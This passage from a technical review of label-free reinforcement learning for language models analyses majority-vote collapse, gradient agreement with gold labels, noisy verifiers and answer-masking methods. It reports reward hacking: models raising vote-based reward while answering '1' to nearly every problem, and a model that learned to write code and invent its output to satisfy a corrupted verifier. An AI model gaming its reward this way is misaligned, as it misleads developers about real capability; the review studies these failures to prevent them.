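The theory fits several earlier findings. SRT stayed stable on the easiest third of DAPO, where the model is already fairly confident. In He and colleagues' runs, collapse came sooner for base models with high initial entropy, which are undecided on more problems. The calculation can also explain why SRT was stable with fixed labels. If the label is always A, the drift is $p(1-p)$ and its slope is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is negative whenever the model favours A. A common shift therefore dies out as long as the model favours its stored labels.

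The formula's prediction about group size is harder to compare with experiments. In Ding's simulations, increasing the group from 3 rollouts to 16 raised the critical number of problems from about 540 to 1,557. On DAPO, He et al. found that larger groups led to earlier collapse, within 220 updates with 16 rollouts and 180 with 32, while the model lasted a full pass through the data with 8. Both results could be true, because DAPO may be above the critical number for every group size, and the formula doesn't predict how fast collapse happens. Still, developers can't rely on larger groups to prevent collapse.

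### Simulations of the theory

Ding simulated this two-answer model with random batches, sampled rollouts and actual votes. The initially preferred answer was correct on 80% of the problems. With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, the critical number of problems was about 536. With far fewer problems, the model settled on the initially preferred answer to each one, and accuracy stayed near 80%. With far more, it ended up giving the same answer to every problem, the majority reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%. Near the critical number, the outcome depended on chance and was decided within about the first 100 passes.

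The simulations mostly confirmed how the critical number depends on each quantity:

- Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered it from 5,750 to 60, slightly faster than $1/\lambda^2$ because the noise also depends on the coupling.
- Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 only raised it from 355 to 765.
- When every problem started above the unstable range, not one changed its answer, even with ten times the usual training.
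- When 30% of the problems started out uncertain and the rest confident, the model still collapsed, but only at about 14,700 problems.

The formula is less accurate for the critical number itself. Solving the equations without the approximations or sampling noise lowers the 4.605 in the worked example to 3.60 and the critical number from 224 to about 175. In simulations with sampling noise and the same coupling and confidence, the critical number was only about 100. With Adam, a common optimiser for language models, it was about nine times higher.

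Problems can also affect each other in a way that prevents collapse. If sharpening one problem makes the model more confident in its *own preferred answer* to each of the others, all problems leave the unstable range sooner. With a protective coupling of strength $\mu$, the growth exponent becomes

$$\Lambda=\frac{\lambda^2N\,G}{1+\mu^2N},$$

which can never exceed $\lambda^2G/\mu^2$. In the simulations, collapse required an exponent of about 2.6, so a strong enough protective coupling makes any number of problems safe. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\mu=0.05$, no run collapsed even with 32,768 problems.

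### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding also tested the theory on a two-layer Transformer, a tiny version of the network that most language models use. Each input has six digits, and the network classifies it by whether the first three or the last three have the larger sum. Ding first trained the network briefly with correct labels, until it was 82% to 92% accurate, and then continued training with majority voting alone.

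In one version, the network can't push all answers in the same direction. It processes each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts one output from the other, so anything it adds to every output cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. When Ding added a shared term to the output, collapse returned, and with a strong shared term it occurred in 335 of 336 runs. For this network at least, the experiments show that a shared direction can cause collapse. In the ordinary version, collapse depended on the number of problems. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

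Predicting collapse in advance was much less successful. Before majority voting began, Ding measured how strongly the problems affected each other, then used these measurements in the simulation. On average, the simulation predicted a 46% chance of collapse, but 71% of the 924 runs collapsed. It also predicted whether most runs would collapse for each of 154 combinations of setting and training-set size. It was right for 71% of them, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%.

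The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk. When a run that collapsed was paired with one that didn't, the simulation assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run about 87% of the time. Most of this success came from separating out the networks with no shared direction. For the ordinary networks, its predictions were right for 67% of combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 81%. In one setting, the measurements implied that a common shift would hardly grow, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

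One reason for the errors is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within the first pass. But the couplings in the ordinary networks changed much less, so this doesn't explain why those networks collapsed more often than predicted.

Ding did not test a pretrained language model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports gradient measurements that seem to support the opposite conclusion, because the errors from wrong votes showed no common direction across problems.

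### A bonus for varied answers

Ding's theory also suggests that adding a bonus of $\beta H(\bar p)$ to the training objective could prevent the model from giving every problem the same answer. Here $\bar p$ is the average probability of answer A across the batch, and $H$ is the entropy. The bonus is largest when the batch is split evenly between A and B, and the model can still become certain of its answer to each problem.

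A common shift moves $\bar p$ away from one half, and the bonus pushes it back. This changes the growth rate of the shift from $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)$ to

$$\eta\lambda^2\big(F'(a)-4\beta[p(1-p)]^2\big).$$

The bonus has to be largest when the model is undecided, where $F'$ is $1/8$ and $p(1-p)$ is $1/4$, so the shift stops growing once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. In the simulations, which used up to 8,192 problems, no run with $\beta$ of at least 0.5 collapsed, and accuracy stayed at about 78% when initial confidence was 0.5. Ding notes that the bonus is unsuitable when some answers really are much more common than others.

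In the Transformer, the bonus kept the network from collapsing to a single answer but didn't prevent the loss of accuracy. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs ended with the same answer to nearly every input. With $\beta$ of at least 0.5, none of the 24 runs did, but accuracy on new inputs still fell from 82% to around 50%, which is no better than guessing. The network gave both answers about equally often and with high confidence, but it followed a rule that had little to do with the sums. Training had strengthened another shared direction, which moves some answers towards A and others towards B. The bonus doesn't prevent this change because the average over the batch stays near one half.

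## Why wrong votes can still give a useful update

In Ding's theory, the parameters that all problems share drive the collapse. Sharing parameters can also make wrong votes less harmful, because the errors from different problems may push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang measured this cancellation on five models before any reinforcement learning. Over a large enough batch, majority voting would have changed the parameters in almost the same direction as gold labels, even though many votes were wrong.

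### Comparing two rewards on the same responses

A *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises some quantity fastest. For problem $i$, GRPO adds up the gradients of its responses' log-probabilities, each multiplied by the response's advantage:

$$g_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{ij}).$$

The update for a batch is the sum of these vectors over its problems. A different reward changes only the advantages. Wilson and colleagues therefore stored a compressed gradient for each of the 16 responses per problem and calculated the update each reward would have produced from the same responses. They left out the division by the standard deviation, but including it made almost no difference.

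They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposite ones. Two gold updates from different problems fall well short of 1, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. For a fair benchmark, they split the problems at random into halves A and B and calculated three cosines:

- $X$ compares the majority-vote update on A with the gold update on B.
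- $Y$ compares the gold updates on A and B.
- $Z$ compares the majority-vote updates on A and B.

If $X$ is about as high as $Y$, a majority-vote update is as close to a gold update as another gold update would be.

All three cosines still depend on the number of problems. To correct for this, suppose that each half's update is an expected update, $m_{\text{mv}}$ or $m_{\text{gold}}$, plus noise from the choice of problems. The noise in A is independent of the noise in B, so it averages out of the inner products, but it makes the vectors longer. With $L_{\text{mv}}$ and $L_{\text{gold}}$ for the actual lengths,

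$$X\approx\frac{m_{\text{mv}}\cdot m_{\text{gold}}}{L_{\text{mv}}L_{\text{gold}}},\qquad Y\approx\frac{\|m_{\text{gold}}\|^2}{L_{\text{gold}}^2},\qquad Z\approx\frac{\|m_{\text{mv}}\|^2}{L_{\text{mv}}^2}.$$

The lengths cancel in the *corrected cosine*,

$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}\approx\frac{m_{\text{mv}}\cdot m_{\text{gold}}}{\|m_{\text{mv}}\|\,\|m_{\text{gold}}\|},$$

which estimates the agreement with an unlimited number of problems. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

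| Model | Problems | Gold vs gold ($Y$) | Majority vs gold ($X$) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

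The corrected cosine is close to 1 on every model, but the precision of the estimate varies. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the lower end of the interval is 0.921, which would mean an angle of 23 degrees between the two updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the lower end would mean an angle of about 9 degrees.

### Most of the change comes from other problems

A wrong label does limited damage to its own problem because the rest of the batch has much more influence on the model's answer. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed its output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output on the two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in batches of 64.

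These percentages make a problem's influence look smaller than it is. The measure grows with the square of the step size, since a step ten times as long produced about a hundred times the change. A share of 0.38% therefore corresponds to a push about 6% as strong as that of the whole batch. The share is also much larger in small batches, ranging from 3% to 30% with eight problems.

Wilson and colleagues then looked at 76 problems with a wrong majority in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. Using a linear approximation, they estimated that the majority-vote update would still raise the gold reward on 82% of them. They also split the cosine between this update and each problem's gold gradient into two parts. The other problems in the batch contributed 0.075 on average, nearly the same as with gold labels (0.074), and the problem's own mislabelled gradient contributed 0.007. The problem's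 own contribution is slightly positive, perhaps because a wrong vote still penalises all the other wrong answers.

Credit assignment at the problem level can work without anyone identifying the wrongly labelled problems, but only if the errors from those problems don't push the update in a common direction.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

To separate harmless errors from harmful ones, split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

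$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp .$$

The *shrinkage* $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold update that is missing. As long as it is below 1, it acts like a lower learning rate. The *misdirection* is the relative length of the other part, $R_\perp=\|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$. Together they determine the cosine:

$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}},G_{\text{gold}})=\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R_\perp^2}}.$$

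In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the shrinkage $\beta$ was -0.055 and $R_\perp$ was 0.428, which gives a cosine of 0.927. Because $\beta$ was negative, the majority-vote update went slightly further in the gold direction than the gold update did.

How misdirection changes with batch size depends on how vectors add up. Take $B$ vectors with a mean squared length of $s^2$, and let their *alignment* $\rho$ be the average inner product between two of them, divided by $s^2$. Expanding the square of their sum gives $B$ squared lengths and $B(B-1)$ inner products, so

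$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|^2=Bs^2\big[1+(B-1)\rho\big].$$

The length of the sum of $B$ vectors grows as $\sqrt B$ when they have no alignment, as in a random walk, but grows in proportion to $B$ when their alignment $\rho$ is positive and $B$ exceeds about $1/\rho$.

Now let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the problems have wrong labels. Only these $\varepsilon B$ problems contribute errors, while all $B$ contribute to the gold update. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ describe the parts of the errors at right angles to the gold update, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ the gold gradients. Dividing one sum by the other gives

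$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

The table shows this for a case where 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors and gold gradients are equal in size. The gold alignment is 0.022, the value for Qwen3-4B-Base on problems where the majority vote is correct. The angles are calculated assuming no shrinkage.

| Problems per update | Misdirection, unaligned errors | Angle from gold | Misdirection, error alignment 0.045 | Angle from gold |
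|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 29° | 0.61 | 31° |
| 64 | 0.41 | 22° | 0.59 | 31° |
| 256 | 0.25 | 14° | 0.58 | 30° |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 4° | 0.57 | 30° |

For 16 problems, unaligned errors give a misdirection of $\sqrt{0.4/(1+15\times0.022)}\approx0.55$, which tends to zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. Aligned errors leave a minimum of $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, about 0.57 here, however large the batch. The formula doesn't cover shrinkage of the gold component. If wrong labels remove most of that component, a larger batch won't restore it.

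On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from majority voting had an alignment of 0.0004 on problems with a correct majority and 0.0002 on problems with a wrong one. (The first group has errors because the researchers classified the problems with a separate set of responses.) A random reward gave 0.0003 and 0.0007, so the voting errors were no more aligned than noise. The gold gradients had alignments of 0.022 and 0.0066. As the batch grew, the sum of the errors grew like a random walk, while the sum of the gold gradients grew faster and faster.

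### Random errors and errors with a common rule

The theory makes a sharp prediction for random mistakes. Suppose that a faulty script flips each gold reward $r$ with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else. The expected reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon(1-r)=(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)G_{\text{gold}}$. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction as the update from gold rewards but is 40% as long.

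Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared it with flips that follow a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. They also tried several rewards that favour the same kind of response on every problem.

| Reward | Responses whose reward differs from gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold, random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
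| | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Gold, flips by length rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| | 31.4% | -0.129 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.969 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |
| Response length | not applicable | -0.415 |

At its lowest setting, the length rule changed only slightly more rewards than majority voting did, but it turned the update by about 39 degrees. The kind of error matters more here than the number. The result for 30% random flips is less certain than the others because the update was too noisy to give a reliable interval.

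Errors that share a direction don't always ruin the update, though. The reward model's errors had an alignment of 0.054, higher than the length rule's (0.042 to 0.048), yet its update stayed within about 11 degrees of the gold update. Alignment alone therefore can't predict the outcome, which also depends on how large the errors are and whether they oppose the gold update. At 31% flips, the length rule's update had a negative cosine with the gold update, which is possible only if the errors more than cancelled the gold component.

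After adjustment for length, the corrected cosine for self-certainty was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.79 and 0.76 on the two Llama models. Without the adjustment, it fell to 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhao and colleagues had observed adding unrelated problems to its answers. Majority voting did better on every model, but only the interval for Qwen3-1.7B-Base is narrow enough to rule out a deviation as small as the reward model's.

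### Evidence from noisy verifiers

Research on faulty answer-checking programs, or *verifiers*, supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, allow different rates for the two kinds of mistake. If the verifier accepts a fraction $\rho_0$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho_1$ of correct ones, the useful signal is multiplied by

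$$J=1-\rho_0-\rho_1.$$

With equal rates, $J$ equals the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ from above. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls if it is negative. Both analyses assume that correctness is the only property of a response that affects whether the verifier makes a mistake.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. On programming tasks, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak reward of 0.892 when the verifier made each kind of mistake 5% of the time, and 0.869 at 30%. These are mostly single runs, and the peak doesn't show whether reward fell later. The effect depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. It also notes that, with a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, random errors can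 not only slow learning but also lower final accuracy.

Systematic errors can do much more harm than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier they could corrupt in chosen ways. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in a certain format. But when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to the figures in *Checking the Checkers*. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, because the model learned to write code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic carefully. This can happen even if the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at first, because training makes the rewarded mistake more common.

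Majority voting differs from these cases because its wrong labels come from the model itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that appear in the model's rollouts from those that don't. If no rollout matches a wrong label, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect. A majority answer always matches some rollouts, so a wrong one usually reinforces an error. Experiments with randomly altered labels can therefore underestimate the risk of voting. For example, Yiping Wang and colleagues got good results with 60% of labels randomly altered, though with 90% altered, the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled problem.

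In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as fixed labels. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong. When all were wrong, it was 9.8 points lower, no better than with a format reward. They also found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" labels used by Shao and colleagues were correct, so part of the gain from those labels may have come from correct answers.

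These losses are compatible with the gradient measurements. When all the labels are wrong, there are no correct labels to offset the errors, and the gold component may shrink to whatever the two rewards have in common, such as a readable final answer. Zhu and Kang also used the same labels for three passes, so the model trained on each error three times. With fewer wrong labels, the damage depends on the model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answers, and most runs stayed close to clean training with up to 30% replaced. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, but on graph problems both Qwen's and Llama's results got worse at 50%.

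### Limits of the gradient comparison

The gradient comparison covers only *mixed* groups, in which some responses match the gold label and others don't, because other groups have no gold gradient to compare with. In the first batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, this restriction excluded 92 of 256 problems. Judging by the published counts, nearly all of these problems had no correct responses, but majority voting can still reward one of the wrong answers.

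When Wilson and colleagues included these problems, the corrected cosine was 0.985 (interval 0.940 to 1.073). Misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, but the component along the gold update also grew, so the uncorrected cosine fell only from 0.93 to about 0.89. A harder set of problems would have more such groups, and the published comparison doesn't test how much the errors would cancel there.

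Some of the agreement may come from formatting. At the start of training, a third of the responses had no readable answer, and these earned 0 under both rewards. Learning to finish with a readable answer could account for much of the direction that gold gradients share across problems. The controls don't include a format-only reward, which would show how much.

Agreement between updates at one checkpoint also doesn't mean that two runs will reach the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote and gold rewards, using the same 256 problems at every step. After 20 steps, the majority-vote update was within 14 degrees of the gold update on the same batch. Yet accuracy on MATH-500, measured by the majority of 64 answers, had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with gold labels. The difference was smaller for single answers, where accuracy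 rose 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with gold labels. Doubling the batch for majority voting didn't close the gap, so misdirection within a batch is unlikely to explain it.

Training on votes corrected some errors on problems outside the training set. Of 66 difficult MATH-500 problems that the starting model's majority got wrong, 13 (19.7%) had a correct majority after 20 steps. Resampling alone changed wrong majorities to correct ones 7.3% of the time. The difference supports the idea that useful updates carry over between problems, but better formatting could also have contributed.

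### How this fits with collapse on large datasets

He and colleagues saw collapse on large training sets but not on small ones, and this difference must arise over many updates. Cancellation within a batch can't explain it. All the runs in that comparison used 32 problems per update, so errors could cancel equally well in each run.

Wilson and colleagues measured part of this process by comparing the errors at steps 3 to 11 of their majority-vote run. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The errors therefore had a small part in common, and their sum grew slightly faster than a random walk. Over the same run, the gap between the majority reward and accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15, but it hardly changed in the gold run. These direct measurements cover only one model and a short period.

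Applying these results to collapse requires inference. If errors stayed the same size and kept an alignment of 0.03, while the gold gradients kept theirs at 0.40, the accumulated error would shrink relative to the accumulated gold signal. By the formula for sums, the ratio after 1,000 updates would be about 28% of what it was after one. Slow accumulation at a constant rate would therefore not be enough for the errors to take over. They would also have to grow or become more aligned, or the gold signal would have to fade.

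The feedback in Ding's theory could make the errors more aligned, because it amplifies a slight shared imbalance, and a larger training set gives it more time to do so. In the theory, the pushes cancel at first, which is consistent with the finding of almost no initial alignment. The gradient measurements can't rule out a small initial imbalance. At an alignment of 0.0004, a common direction would start to dominate the summed errors only at around 2,500 problems. Ding tested the theory only in simulations and a small Transformer, so applying it to pretrained language models is an inference.

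Small training sets have the opposite problem. If all 32 problems appear in every update, a wrong vote that doesn't change pushes the model in a similar direction each time, so the errors don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues therefore warn against revisiting the same problems. But the small runs by He and colleagues stayed stable, even one that started with wrong majority votes on all 32 problems. This fits their explanation, localized overfitting, if the errors accumulated mainly as wrong answers to those 32 problems. That is an inference, because nobody has measured how closely the errors align over repeated passes.

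Early agreement with gold labels doesn't show whether a run will be stable. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current votes with votes from the untrained model. The replacement votes were nearly as accurate but gave only 63% of the gold component, compared with 98% for current votes. However, Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes from the untrained model made long training much more stable. Current votes can therefore give a better update at one step and still allow the drift that later causes collapse. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the gradient measurements throughout a collapse, both on a large training set and over many passes through a small one.

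## Assigning credit to tokens and steps within a response

Errors from different problems can partly cancel in a large batch, but every token within a single response still gets the same advantage. When responses misread a problem in the same way and their answer wins the vote, training reinforces both the misreading and the correct algebra that follows it.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) respond in *Don't Peek at the Answer* by blocking the update on the answer itself. Other researchers score the steps or tokens of a response separately but then combine the scores into one number, which the optimiser again applies to every token.

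### Why averages miss the decisive tokens

A few tokens in a response matter far more than the rest. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, measured the size of each token's gradient and found that 5% of tokens accounted for about half the total, and 10% for about 70%.

A confidence reward averaged over tokens gives every token equal weight, even when a few of them determine whether the solution is right. Suppose a 300-token solution has three decisive tokens, such as those that choose the method, each with a probability of 0.5. The other 297 tokens are routine and have a probability of 0.98 each. Raising the decisive tokens to 0.9 adds 1.76 to the log-probability of the response, while raising the routine ones to 0.99 adds 3.02. The reward therefore increases more when the wording becomes slightly more predictable than when the model becomes much more confident about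 its method.

The position of uncertain passages in a response can be more informative than the response's average uncertainty. In their work on entropy centroids, Zhao and colleagues used this position to choose among 64 finished responses to each AIME 2025 problem. GPT-OSS-120B's individual responses were correct 76.5% of the time. Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty gave 70.0% accuracy, while choosing the one whose uncertain passages came earliest gave 90.0%. With Ministral-3-14B, however, self-certainty did slightly better (43.3% against 40.0%, a difference of one problem).

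### A collapse in the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues recorded how ordinary majority voting fails. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 7,500 MATH problems, with 128 problems per update and eight rollouts per problem. Each rollout earned 1 point for matching the majority answer and 1 for giving a readable answer, for a maximum reward of 2. During training, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem. About 2.4% of the gold answers are 1, so the model was probably right only on those problems.

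SRT had also ended with a model that always answered 1, but its responses were a few unrelated tokens around the answer box. Ye and colleagues show a response with sound reasoning. Asked for the sum of the positions of a function's two vertical asymptotes, the model solved the quadratic equation correctly, found the asymptotes at $-2/3$ and $-1$, added them to get $-5/3$, and then put 1 in the answer box.

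Measurements over the whole run fit this example. The KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. A KL penalty does little to prevent such a change because it involves so few tokens. Raising the probability of a one-token answer from 2% to 99% gives a KL estimate of about 2.9, while doubling the probability of each of 300 reasoning tokens gives about $300\times0.19\approx58$. The KL coefficient in this run was 0.005, five times SRT's, which may be why the reasoning stayed readable.

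Ye and colleagues also explain how one answer can spread across unrelated problems. They treat the final answer as a single choice and give answer $k$ to problem $x$ the score

$$\ell_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k.$$

The vector $h(x)$ is the model's internal state just before the answer. The bias $b_k$ is the same for every problem, so it is a concrete example of the shared parameter in Ding's theory. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi(k\mid x)$. If rollout $i$ gives the answer $z_i$ and has the advantage $A_i$, the group changes $b_k$ in proportion to

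$$\sum_i A_i\big(\mathbb{1}[z_i=k]-\pi(k\mid x)\big)=\sum_{i:\,z_i=k}A_i.$$

The second term drops out because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Rollouts with the winning answer have positive advantages, so $b_1$ rises whenever 1 wins a vote that isn't unanimous. This makes 1 more likely on every other problem, where it can then win more votes. With gold labels, an answer of 1 would have a negative advantage in any mixed group whose gold label is something else, which would lower $b_1$.

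The proof shows that a model that always gives the same answer tends to return to that state after a small disturbance, but not that every run will reach that state. He and colleagues' runs on 32 and 128 problems did not reach it.

### Blocking the update on the answer

Outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO) still uses the final answers to calculate rewards, but the optimiser ignores the tokens inside the answer box. Each token's contribution becomes

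$$m_{i,t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big),$$

where the mask $m_{i,t}$ is 0 for tokens inside the box and 1 for all others, including the tokens that form the box. In the asymptote example, the reward for agreement could no longer directly raise the probability of writing 1 in the box. It could only strengthen the text before it.

Training was stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual gradient, got gradually worse at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters. It was also stable when the answer tokens were rewarded only for correct formatting.

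OM-GRPO also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a share of the vote, as EMPO does. To estimate this share from only eight rollouts, it shows the model every ordered pair of solutions and asks for a short final answer, which adds 56 answers to the original eight. Suppose that five rollouts give 12 and three give 15, but 40 of the 56 comparisons give 15. The share for 15 then rises from $3/8$ to $43/64$, or 67%, making it the majority answer. Because the same model makes the comparisons, they can repeat its systematic errors.

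Extra comparisons seem to use computing time better than extra rollouts do. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, masking without the comparisons averaged 34.4% accuracy with either 8 or 64 rollouts per problem. Adding the comparisons to 8 rollouts raised this to 35.2% and took about a quarter as long as using 64 rollouts. The gain in accuracy is small compared with the reported uncertainty.

### Results with masking

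The table shows average accuracy in percent on nine tests of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Untrained | Gold | Majority vote | Self-certainty | OM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

For methods that collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues report the best checkpoint on a labelled validation set. The table therefore doesn't show OM-GRPO's main advantage, that it needs no labels to decide when to stop. Its performance stayed close to that of gold-label training over ten passes through MATH, or about 580 updates. Removing only the mask lowered the average for Qwen3-1.7B-Base by one point and brought the collapse back.

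A stronger starting model delayed the problem but did not remove it. With majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base's score on the validation problems rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%. With OM-GRPO, its score peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%.

Ye and colleagues also trained on the test questions, as in TTRL. They report that OM-GRPO beat majority voting by 4.24 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but this figure is an average of two measures. The next table shows them separately, each averaged over five mathematics tests. "Solved at least once" counts a problem as solved if any of 4 to 16 attempts is correct.

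| Model | Measure | Untrained | Majority vote | OM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Single answer | 27.3 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| | Solved at least once | 49.6 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Single answer | 27.6 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| | Solved at least once | 46.3 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single answer | 29.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| | Solved at least once | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.2 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods are equally accurate on single answers, so the benefit of OM-GRPO is that it keeps the model's attempts varied. Ye and colleagues write that majority voting lowered Llama's single-answer accuracy, but the separate figures show that this accuracy rose by more than 5 points, while the number of problems solved at least once fell.

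In open-ended writing, the model was rewarded for low entropy on the text between two answer tags. Without masking, it soon collapsed to writing just three dots there for nearly every prompt. With masking, writing quality fell at first and then recovered.

### Wrong votes after masking

Masking changes which tokens the reward affects but doesn't make the vote more accurate. If five of eight rollouts misread a problem and answer 12, OM-GRPO still reinforces the misreading and the steps that follow from it. Within a response, every reasoning token still has the same advantage.

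Ye and colleagues claim to prove that masking prevents the model from giving the same answer to every question, so better reasoning is the only viable way to raise the reward. The proof doesn't establish this, because solutions usually state their result in the last line of reasoning, before the box, and the mask doesn't cover that line. A model could learn to end every derivation with "so the answer is 1" and then copy the number into the box. The argument against this is that changing the reasoning incurs a larger KL penalty, but changing one sentence would add little to the penalty. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, since no such shortcut appeared in them.

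The evidence that OM-GRPO improves reasoning is limited. On AIME 2025, an evaluator that saw only the problem and the reasoning gave OM-GRPO a correctness score of 89.3 and majority voting 77.8. Yet only 2.5% of the OM-GRPO model's answers on that test were right, so the evaluator must have accepted a lot of reasoning that led to wrong answers. On three competitions held after Qwen2.5-7B's release, OM-GRPO averaged 3.3%, majority voting 2.2% and gold-label training 4.2%. These scores are too low to show much about reasoning on new problems.

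Ye and colleagues also followed 3,795 training problems that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts. The model produced at least one correct rollout for about 65% of them during training. This shows that a model can get past its early failures, but the count includes lucky answers and can only increase as the model makes more attempts.

### PRISM and process reward models

Some researchers score the reasoning directly with a *process reward model*, a separate model trained to judge individual steps. Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) combine one with self-certainty in *PRISM*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH for 300 updates, using Intuitor's settings, to check how well internal rewards track accuracy.

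They compared the average reward and average accuracy of the rollouts throughout training. The correlation over a moving window was close to zero for self-certainty, average token-level entropy and average log-probability. Self-certainty stayed high when accuracy collapsed. They also list self-consistency among the weakly correlated signals, but they plot only the other three and give no exact coefficients.

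A near-zero correlation over time means that a developer can't use the average reward to monitor accuracy. But GRPO depends on how the rollouts for each problem rank, and a second measurement comes closer to testing that ranking. Ghimire and colleagues scored responses to MATH-500 and reported an effect size. Their counts indicate that it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scoring would give about 0.5.

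| Responses from | Score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after self-certainty training | Self-certainty | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after PRISM | Self-certainty | 0.77 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-3B | Process reward model | 0.89 |

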